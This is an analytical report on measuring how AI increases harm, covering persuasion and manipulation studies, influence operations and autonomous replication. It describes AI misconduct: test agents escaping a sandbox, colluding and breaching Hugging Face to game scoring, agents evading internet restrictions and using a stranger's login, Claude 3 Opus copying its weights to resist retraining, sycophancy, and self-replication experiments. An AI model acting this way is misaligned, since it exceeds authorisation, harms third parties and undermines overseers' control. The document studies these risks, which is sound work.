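Suppose an operation spends $10,000 a month, half on writers and half on the fake accounts and advertising that put articles in front of readers. It reaches 50,000 people and moves them by an average of 1 point on a 100-point scale, and a fifth of the change lasts. Its influence is 50,000 × 1 × 0.2, or 10,000 lasting points. AI then makes text 100 times cheaper, so the operation can spend about $100 on text and $9,900 on distribution, which roughly doubles its reach. If effect and persistence stay the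 same, its influence also doubles, to about 20,000 points. The uplift ratio for influence is therefore about 2, even though text costs fell by a factor of 100.

Even the doubling may be an overestimate, since it assumes that each extra dollar of distribution reaches as many new people as the last. It may reach fewer, because platforms delete fake accounts and readers have limited time. But AI might increase reach directly by running the accounts, or increase the effect by replacing articles with conversations. Most experiments measure only E, a few include a later follow-up to measure P, and hardly any provide evidence about R.

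### Articles and chatbots

In one early experiment, the measured uplift depended heavily on what the comparison group received. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns, and versions written by GPT-3, a model released in 2020, on 8,221 American adults. About 24% of people who had read nothing on a topic agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with about 47% of those who read an original article and 44% of those who read a GPT-3 version.

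The AI articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points compared with no message, but agreement was about 4 points lower than with human propaganda. Only the comparison with human propaganda shows what a propagandist would gain by switching to AI, which in this case was text that was almost free but slightly less persuasive. When a person edited the instructions and picked the best results, the AI articles did at least as well as the human propaganda. The model is long obsolete, but few later studies have used real propaganda as the baseline.

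The largest study of chatbot persuasion did not test human-written messages, so it does not measure how much AI would help a human propagandist. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reported experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes and then rated the statement again. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which shows how much conversation adds to AI-written text.

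The study's comparisons between models bear on who could benefit. The team trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. An operator without access to the best models could use the same technique and avoid a developer's safeguards. By contrast, tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point.

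*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbot persuasion during real elections. In an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points. These effects are larger than those other studies have usually found for television-style political adverts. The experiments had no human persuader, so they do not measure uplift over what a campaign's own staff could achieve.

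### AI against human persuaders

The closest thing to an uplift study came a year later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly matched members of the public with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included debating champions who chose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

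| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI's effect ÷ human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The last column can be read as an uplift ratio for an operator who replaces human persuaders with a model, and it depends heavily on whom the operator could otherwise have hired. It differs from the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues define because no group of human persuaders worked with AI. A debater who used the model to find facts might have been more persuasive than either the model or a human working alone.

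The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number correlated closely with persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

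To stop people from pasting in AI text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting. This also prevented the humans from sending prepared answers, which a real propagandist could do. The experiment may therefore overstate AI's lead over a well-organised human team, although nobody knows by how much.

The operator's largest gain is in cost. The untrained persuaders earned £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in labour. A commercial model can write the AI's side of that conversation, which is fewer than 2,000 words, for pennies.

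In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the same team asked participants in the political experiments for their opinions again to see whether the effects had lasted. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, even though the ratio of the two effects grew from 1.8 to nearly 5. The difference is the better guide here because the ratio's denominator is close to zero. In the team's 2025 experiments, about 60% of one model's effect had gone after a month, which suggests that most of the fading happens early.

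The experiment also measured behaviour. People gave an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI, and an extra 7p after talking to professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Google's manipulation studies

Only some forms of persuasion are harmful, and Google DeepMind has tried to study those separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or exaggerated fear. Its nine studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements after talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way.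 The comparison group instead read six short cards arguing for the same side.

Among people who began by disagreeing with that side, these were the proportions who switched when the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics:

| Topic | After the chatbot | After the cards | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 31% | 1.6 | +18 points |
| Investments | 65% | 35% | 1.9 | +30 points |
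| Health supplements | 55% | 46% | 1.2 | +9 points |

The cards are a weak stand-in for a human manipulator because they can't answer objections, as a person or the chatbot could. They were also unusually persuasive in the health studies, where they appeared as reviews from other users, which may partly explain the lower ratio there. Akbulut and colleagues say that they studied only the model as manipulator, not its use as a tool for writing propaganda, so their results don't show how much an operator gains.

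A second finding was that the model often changed minds about equally well whether or not it was told to use manipulative tactics. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, perhaps because people resent them. Counting tactics therefore measures a model's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it tries, but is a poor guide to its success.

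A model's propensity to comply still matters, because an operator gains nothing from a model that refuses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested models from late 2025 and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed to argue for plainly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, including requests to promote mass murder. The study did not measure whether the arguments would have convinced anyone.

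Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people that used an older model as a second baseline. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models", where "uplift" means only an improvement on the previous model. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a moderate improvement. If the 421 people who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the new and old models, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 10 percentage points, or more for measures that used only some of the participants.

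The table sets out what each experiment compared.

| Study | Comparison | Main result | Does it measure a propagandist's uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | No message | +19 points | No |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Human-written propaganda | −4 points | Yes, for articles |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | +9.4 points | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Message written by the same model | 41% to 52% stronger | No |
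| Lin and colleagues | No human persuader | About 1.5 to 10 points | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Human persuaders | +4.1 to +8.2 points | Nearly, for text conversations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | +9 to +30 points | Only over fixed text |
| Google, 2025 | Older model | No significant difference | No |

### What real operations have gained

Participants in experiments are paid to read the material, so evidence about reach has to come from real campaigns. The most informative case is DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and spread Russian propaganda. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared its articles before and after September 2023, when its operators began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' stories. The site's daily output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey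 experiment with 880 people, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive and credible as the older ones.

This fits the prediction that AI mainly increases volume. But the study compares only one site before and after, so something other than AI, such as a larger budget, could explain part of the increase. The study also measured what the site published and how readers in a survey reacted, but not how many people's minds the site changed.

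DCWeekly's best-known success owed little to the number of stories it published. In late 2023 it ran a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money, and members of the US Congress repeated it. One story that influential people pass on can reach more readers than thousands that nobody shares. If reach usually depends on such stories, AI helps an operation mainly by giving it more chances to produce one. Doubling the number of stories would then at most double the expected number that spread widely, and it would do less if the extra stories were weaker or competed for the same readers.

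Reports from AI companies have mostly described busy operations with small audiences. When OpenAI published its first account of covert campaigns using its models, in May 2024, it rated all five at level two or lower on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads. Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks* (2025) describes a more advanced use, in which a commercial operation ran more than 100 fake personas through Claude. Claude wrote their posts and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share other users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

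Governments have reported similar activity. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, run with AI software that created fictitious owners for them. Like most such announcements, it included no estimate of the accounts' effect on opinion. In May 2025 France's agency for detecting foreign interference, Viginum, took a more serious view of the network behind DCWeekly after studying 77 of its operations. Several of the false stories had spread widely.

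These reports are biased toward clumsy operations, because companies and governments can describe only the operations they catch, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. The reports also rarely have a baseline for comparison. A campaign that used AI and failed might still have cost less than it would have without AI, which would benefit the operator without harming the public.

The older reports mostly concern posts and articles, whereas the strongest experimental effects come from conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Researchers have not yet published a field study of such an operation comparable to the DCWeekly study.

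### Does persuasion belong among catastrophic risks?

OpenAI and Google answered this question differently within five months. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the framework's criteria, which limit it to severe harms. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of images and text. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

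OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion fails, but several are plausible. The harm must be new, but propaganda predates AI. It must be immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas opinions usually shift slowly and opponents can respond. It must also be severe, and it is difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a set of conversations.

In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, present the change as a way to put the company's research on manipulation into practice and to keep measuring the risk. A DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests, including some with human participants. Google calls the level exploratory and says research on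 severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. In April 2026, it introduced lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation.

The companies may disagree more about what a safety framework is for than about the size of the danger. OpenAI reserved its framework for dangers it could already define and measure, while Google used its own partly to learn about a danger it could not yet define or measure. In practice, a model that reached Google's level would need a review of its safeguards before release, whereas under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no degree of persuasiveness triggers safeguards by itself.

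Google's level is also narrower than the public debate. Google DeepMind (2026) says it covers direct interactions between people and AI, so it would not clearly cover a model that wrote a million convincing posts for a troll farm without talking to anyone.

Several researchers think the fears are overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that supply has never limited the influence of false content, because most people see little of it and those who seek it out already have more than they can read. Better-written falsehoods would add little, they say, because crude ones already satisfy that audience. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, finding that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

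The experiments count against part of this argument, because Simon and colleagues wrote about content that people read or watch, and conversations with current models change opinions more than fixed text does. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless accept much of the argument about reach. They note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so it can matter more for mass persuasion, and that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a political discussion without paying them.

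Suppose, for example, that an election result would change if 50,000 voters switched sides, and that one conversation in a hundred produces a switch that lasts until polling day. The operation would need five million conversations. Human persuaders would cost £14 million at £2.80 per conversation, while a model at 10p per conversation would cost £500,000, or 28 times less. But participants in the 2026 experiments were also paid about £12 an hour to take part. If the operation had to pay its audience at that rate, the total would be £28 million with human persuaders and £14.5 million with AI. The saving would shrink from 28-fold to about twofold because AI doesn't reduce the cost of paying the audience.

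The best reply to the sceptics is that some actors don't have to buy an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that builds a popular chatbot, or a government that controls such a company, could tilt its answers and reach them all at no extra cost. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when two rival campaigns both have the best models, their gains may cancel out, and power may then pass to the model's developer, who decides which positions it will argue for. An uplift study of either campaign would not detect this shift because it treats the rival's tools as fixed.

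The formula for influence also counts every person equally, but some matter far more than others. Persuading a minister, or an engineer who checks whether an AI system is safe, could do great harm even with a reach of one person. The evidence is weakest here, since the experiments used paid volunteers who had little at stake and were talking to strangers. The results are not good evidence that experienced officials would be persuaded as much as the volunteers were, or that they are immune.

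On present evidence, AI greatly reduces the cost of persuasion and moderately increases the immediate effect of a text conversation, but its effect on how many people a message reaches is unknown. Because covert influence operations are limited mainly by reach, this evidence does not establish that they pose a catastrophic risk. It gives more reason for concern about those who already control a communication channel, since they already have reach.

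### Persuasion without an operator

A chatbot can reinforce a user's false beliefs without anyone intending to persuade him. A user who believes that he has discovered a secret law of physics, or that his neighbours are spying on him, may spend weeks describing this to a chatbot that agrees with him and adds supporting detail. Chatbots can become this agreeable through training that rewards answers people like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering and inclined to validate users' doubts and anger.

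An uplift claim needs a threat actor and a goal, and this case has neither. It does have a baseline and an outcome, so it still makes sense to ask whether the user's belief grew stronger, or led to more harm, than it would have if he had talked to friends, searched the internet or kept it to himself. That is hard to determine from individual cases, because people also develop delusions without chatbots.

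Company figures can show how many users have signs of mental illness, but not whether a chatbot caused them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 560,000 people a week. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some and harmed others. The estimate has no control group, so ChatGPT could have caused anything from a large share of these cases to none, or even reduced their number.

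Google's studies offer a little evidence about models that have no instruction to persuade. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the user, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies when the model's only task was to help the user decide. The share rose to 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. The 1.9% figure is only partly reassuring, because the researchers checked for eight tactics, such as guilt and false urgency, but not for simple agreement with a false belief.

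A trial could compare people who use a chatbot with people who do not, but it would need to be very large to detect a rare harm, and researchers could not ethically try to induce delusions. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger trials so far, assigning 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks and measuring loneliness and emotional dependence. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial could compare different kinds of use but could not show what would have happened without it. A more practical experiment would give vulnerable users either a standard model or one trained to question unusual beliefs gently. This would measure the effect of the model's design, which a developer can change.

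## Does uplift apply when no human intends the harm?

Uplift is a measure of how AI changes an attacker's means of reaching a fixed goal. The assumption that the goal is fixed does not hold when AI leads people to attempt attacks they would never have attempted without it, when an agent does damage while working on a harmless task, or when an AI system acts on an aim that nobody gave it.

### People who would not have tried

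In the expected-harm calculation, taking the goal as fixed means holding N, the number of people who attempt an attack, constant. If AI changes N as well as the chance of success, the number of additional successful attacks is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

where 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. A trial can help estimate N₀(p₁ − p₀), the extra successes among people who would have tried anyway. It provides no estimate of (N₁ − N₀)p₁, the successes of newcomers. Suppose 20 people would try in any case, and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds 0.4 expected successes. If AI also draws in 20 newcomers with the same 3% chance, they add another 0.6, so the trial would miss more than half of the increase.

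Ordinary crime offers some evidence that people's goals depend on the means available to them. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell by well over half within six years, probably because a thief without a helmet now attracted attention, while car thefts rose only slightly. Many of the thieves had apparently wanted a motorcycle only if it was easy to steal.

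A motorcycle thief is a poor model for a terrorist, though. The assumption of a fixed goal probably holds best for intelligence services, which attack under orders, and worst for amateur hackers, who may be bored or looking for easy money. The onboarding effect in RAND's trial suggests that AI could draw such people into hacking, but real cases would be better evidence, such as a rise in the share of arrested hackers with no history of hacking.

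The concept of uplift still applies despite this problem, because a newcomer has a harmful goal by the time he attacks. Analysts can keep the measure of uplift and estimate N separately. This approach does not work when no human wants the attack.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nobody asked for an attack on a real organisation, but agents got out of the isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents gained administrator-level control of one group of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It calls this the first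 known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

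Accounts of the agents' motive have changed, but in both the agents were trying to get a passing score. Motive here means the reason an agent gave in its written reasoning. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. METR later concluded that most agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring system was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model classified the motives and METR had no time to check the results closely, so the exact figures are unreliable.

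Agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the flaw. They attacked because they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject that answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the text and received full marks without attacking anyone.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare.

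The agents' task may not count as harmless, because it was a hacking exercise and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But OpenAI also found earlier cases in which the work had nothing to do with hacking. In May, during training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on links it could not open, and it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Other agents needed a protein data file that was missing, and one of them used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to search for it. These incidents did far less damage.

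The agents that looked for ways around the rules usually had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in the agents' messages. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join in.

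OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site had no feature for setting one. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time stamp and was rewarded for completing the task. Such rewards can teach a model to look for ways around its limits, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

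METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the published account. They could not run the research model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long records. Still, OpenAI's own report agrees with theirs on the main facts. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic later found its models had also breached real systems during tests.

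### Uplift without an attacker

An uplift claim about the Hugging Face incident would need a threat actor, and the only candidates are the OpenAI staff who launched the test. The agents might have greatly increased those employees' ability to break into Hugging Face, but estimating that increase would not help anyone predict the attack, because the employees did not want to carry it out. With no human attackers, N is zero, so the expected-harm calculation gives zero whatever the model can do.

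A more useful calculation starts with the work people give to agents:

expected harm = T × q × c × H

T is the number of tasks, q is the chance that an agent attempts something harmful during a task, c is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and H is the harm done by a success. The new quantity, q, is the model's propensity. If people gave agents 10 million tasks, and if one task in 100,000 led to a harmful attempt and 30% of attempts succeeded, there would be 30 harmful incidents, even if every user meant well.

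The value of q depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of the total. But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate at which it compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A single propensity figure for a model therefore means little without a description of the conditions.

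Multiplying T by q also gives only the average number of attempts, and they may come in clusters. The agents in July shared discoveries and assigned one another work, so one agent's decision to attack raised the chance that others would. A company that expected seven isolated attempts might get none for months and then hundreds at once.

### Aims nobody gave

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a version of their assigned goal of passing the test. But 21 of the 100 agents METR classified also cited helping other agents as a reason. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate when they have a tool for it, and thinks the habit spread to situations without the tool. A model can thus acquire a new aim by accident during training, and there is no sharp line between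 pursuing such an aim and pursuing an assigned task badly.

There is also experimental evidence of models resisting their developers' plans. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The researchers had built the situation to bring out this behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to copy themselves.

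Knowing what a model did is not enough to predict whether it will do something similar elsewhere. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how training and working conditions produced those motives.

### How autonomous replication would work

Researchers have studied autonomous replication more than any other possible aim. An AI system with this aim would copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. It would first have to pay for computers or break into them, then copy over its weights and the software that runs the model and lets it act. To persist, the copies would have to find money or more computers and survive attempts to shut them down. Copying does little damage by itself, but the fear is that once copies were running on many machines, nobody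 could stop them all by switching off one system, whatever they went on to do.

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, ran some of the first tests, giving simple agents 12 tasks related to replication. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark for self-replication, summarises the results by saying that agents could complete simple but risky operations and write plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to carry out long tasks. In 2024, METR set out what it called the rogue replication threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. This moved attention from whether a model could copy itself once to whether a population of copies could sustain itself.

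RepliBench, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, divides self-replication into smaller skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, where a model passes a task if any of ten attempts succeeds. This standard is lenient, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time. The tests also scored each skill separately, so they could not show whether a model could carry out the whole sequence. On the institute's broader measure, success at self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

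### The 2026 replication experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a copy of an AI model there, along with the software the copy needed to act as an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table gives results for five models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
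|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4. Each Claude figure rests on fewer than 40 runs, but the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%. The later Claude models improved at the steps after breaking in, which were transferring the model's weights and getting the copy to work. Opus 4 already took control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight.

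Counting refusals as failures lowers these rates considerably for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused in only four of 40 runs.

Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers in this experiment had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore shows how well Opus 4.6 can install a model it has been given. A Claude model trying to escape would also have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems. The Qwen models did copy their own weights. In one demonstration, a person gave the first copy of Qwen3.6-27B its instructions and then did nothing more. The model spread from its first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

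The copies will die out unless each one produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. A copy that succeeds against a fraction s of the targets it tries must therefore try more than 1/s targets. At a success rate of 6%, which the larger Qwen model achieved on the third machine in a chain, each copy would need to try at least 17 targets. At 33% it would need to try four, and at 81% two.

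This arithmetic holds only if there is an endless supply of targets as easy as those in the experiment, and real ones are much harder. Each test server had a single simple flaw, no defences, login details stored where the agent could find them, and the expensive chips that large models need. The researchers also told the agent where to find the server. Air and colleagues think finding enough suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test whether copies could earn money or survive a determined effort to remove them, so the experiment is much better evidence about copying than about persistence.

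A person started every run, so the results are most relevant to deliberate misuse. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI spreading on its own. Uplift applies to that threat much as it does to other attacks that people delegate to agents. The person has a goal, and the natural baseline is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms have existed for decades, and WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017. Researchers could ask how many more machines a criminal would reach with a worm that finds new flaws as it spreads than with a conventional one.

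### The zero baseline

No such baseline exists for an AI system that replicates on its own initiative. Without AI there is no AI to replicate, so the success rate is zero by definition. The uplift ratio would be 6% ÷ 0 for Opus 4 and 81% ÷ 0 for Opus 4.6. Both are infinite, although Opus 4.6 succeeded about 14 times as often. GPT-5 never succeeded, so its ratio would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The ratio can separate models that sometimes succeed from models that never do, but it cannot rank the models that sometimes succeed.

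Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning. This works when the zero baseline is an empirical result, as when a trial finds that no unaided novice can do a task. When no human intends the harm, the baseline is zero by definition, so every model with a single success would trigger the same warning, and a developer would learn nothing from it.

Measuring uplift as a difference in percentage points avoids the infinity, but the comparison still adds no information. For Opus 4.6 the difference is 81 − 0, or 81 points, which is just the model's success rate, so "uplift" in this case means the same thing as capability.

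The same thing happens with OpenAI's "net new" test, which a harm passes if it would be impossible without frontier AI. Autonomous replication passes automatically, as would any other harm defined as an AI system acting by itself. In practice, OpenAI classified it on other grounds, making it a research category in 2025 because the company's account of the threat was not yet mature enough, so the capability alone does not trigger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic made a similar change. Its policy first treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger protection, then as a checkpoint for further assessment, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level of protection.

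### What developers assess instead

Without a useful baseline, developers have to ask whether a model could do the harm, whether it would try, whether it would have the opportunity, and whether safeguards would stop it. The earlier formula already contains three of these. Capability is c, propensity is q, and opportunity depends on T and on what each task lets the agent reach. Safeguards add a factor f, the chance that an attempt gets past them:

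expected harm = T × q × c × f × H

In the example with 30 incidents, safeguards that stopped nine attempts in ten would reduce the number to three. A developer can also lower q through training, or limit opportunity by giving agents fewer permissions. Unlike uplift, each of these can be measured without a comparison group of people working without AI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes severe harm caused by a malicious user with the model's help from severe harm caused by a misaligned model, one that departs from what its developer or user wants, acting by itself. Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse and giving access only to trusted people. To address the risk of misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model is incapable of acting alone, reliably follows human values or instructions, would be caught by overseers, or lacks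 the permissions to do damage.

The Hugging Face incident shows why misuse and harm that no human intends need separate treatment. Restricting access to trusted people could not have prevented the incident, because the users were OpenAI's own researchers. Still, the safeguards against the two overlap. OpenAI designed its filters to block hacking requests from malicious users, but METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions if they had been on.

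The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. This rule did not clearly cover tests, and the agents escaped during one. A misaligned model can do harm as soon as its developer runs it with access to other systems, whereas a policy based on misuse can reasonably treat a model as safe until outsiders can use it.

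Google draws a similar line between misuse and misalignment. It judges misuse against a world without generative AI, but its "stealth and situational awareness" level for misalignment has no baseline and no threat actor. A model reaches this level if it is so capable of learning about its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out that, without extra protections, it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, and may consider the model's propensities, its capabilities and the company's defences. It can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

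That last argument requires good evidence about propensity, which is harder to collect than evidence about capability. One success proves that a model can do something, but a thousand harmless runs don't rule out a harmful attempt later. If a model attempted harm in one run out of a thousand on average, a test of a thousand runs would still have about a 37% chance of finding no attempts. A model may also behave differently in a test, a problem that OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging.

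One approach is to give an agent an ordinary job in conditions that might lead it to misbehave. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to keep work evenly spread across servers while an automated process periodically shuts services down. Researchers watch whether an agent copies itself to keep the service going. The agent has a practical reason to replicate but no malicious instructions, so the test is closer to the circumstances of the Hugging Face incident than an experiment that orders a model to copy itself.

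### What a new model adds

Defenders of a comparative approach have a good answer to the problem of the zero baseline. The world without AI is no longer one of the options. A developer deciding whether to release a model can compare it with the AI systems that people are already running, and the baseline is then above zero. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time, and anyone can download it. Measured against that, GPT-5.4 has a ratio of 1 and Opus 4.6 a ratio of about 2.4. (The comparison is rough, because the GPT and Claude models had to move a much larger file.)

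Both companies allow for this reasoning. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its protections remain stronger than the other developer's. Google considers what other public models can do when it assesses misuse. For misalignment, it lists the model's own propensities and the history of related incidents as factors instead of this comparison.

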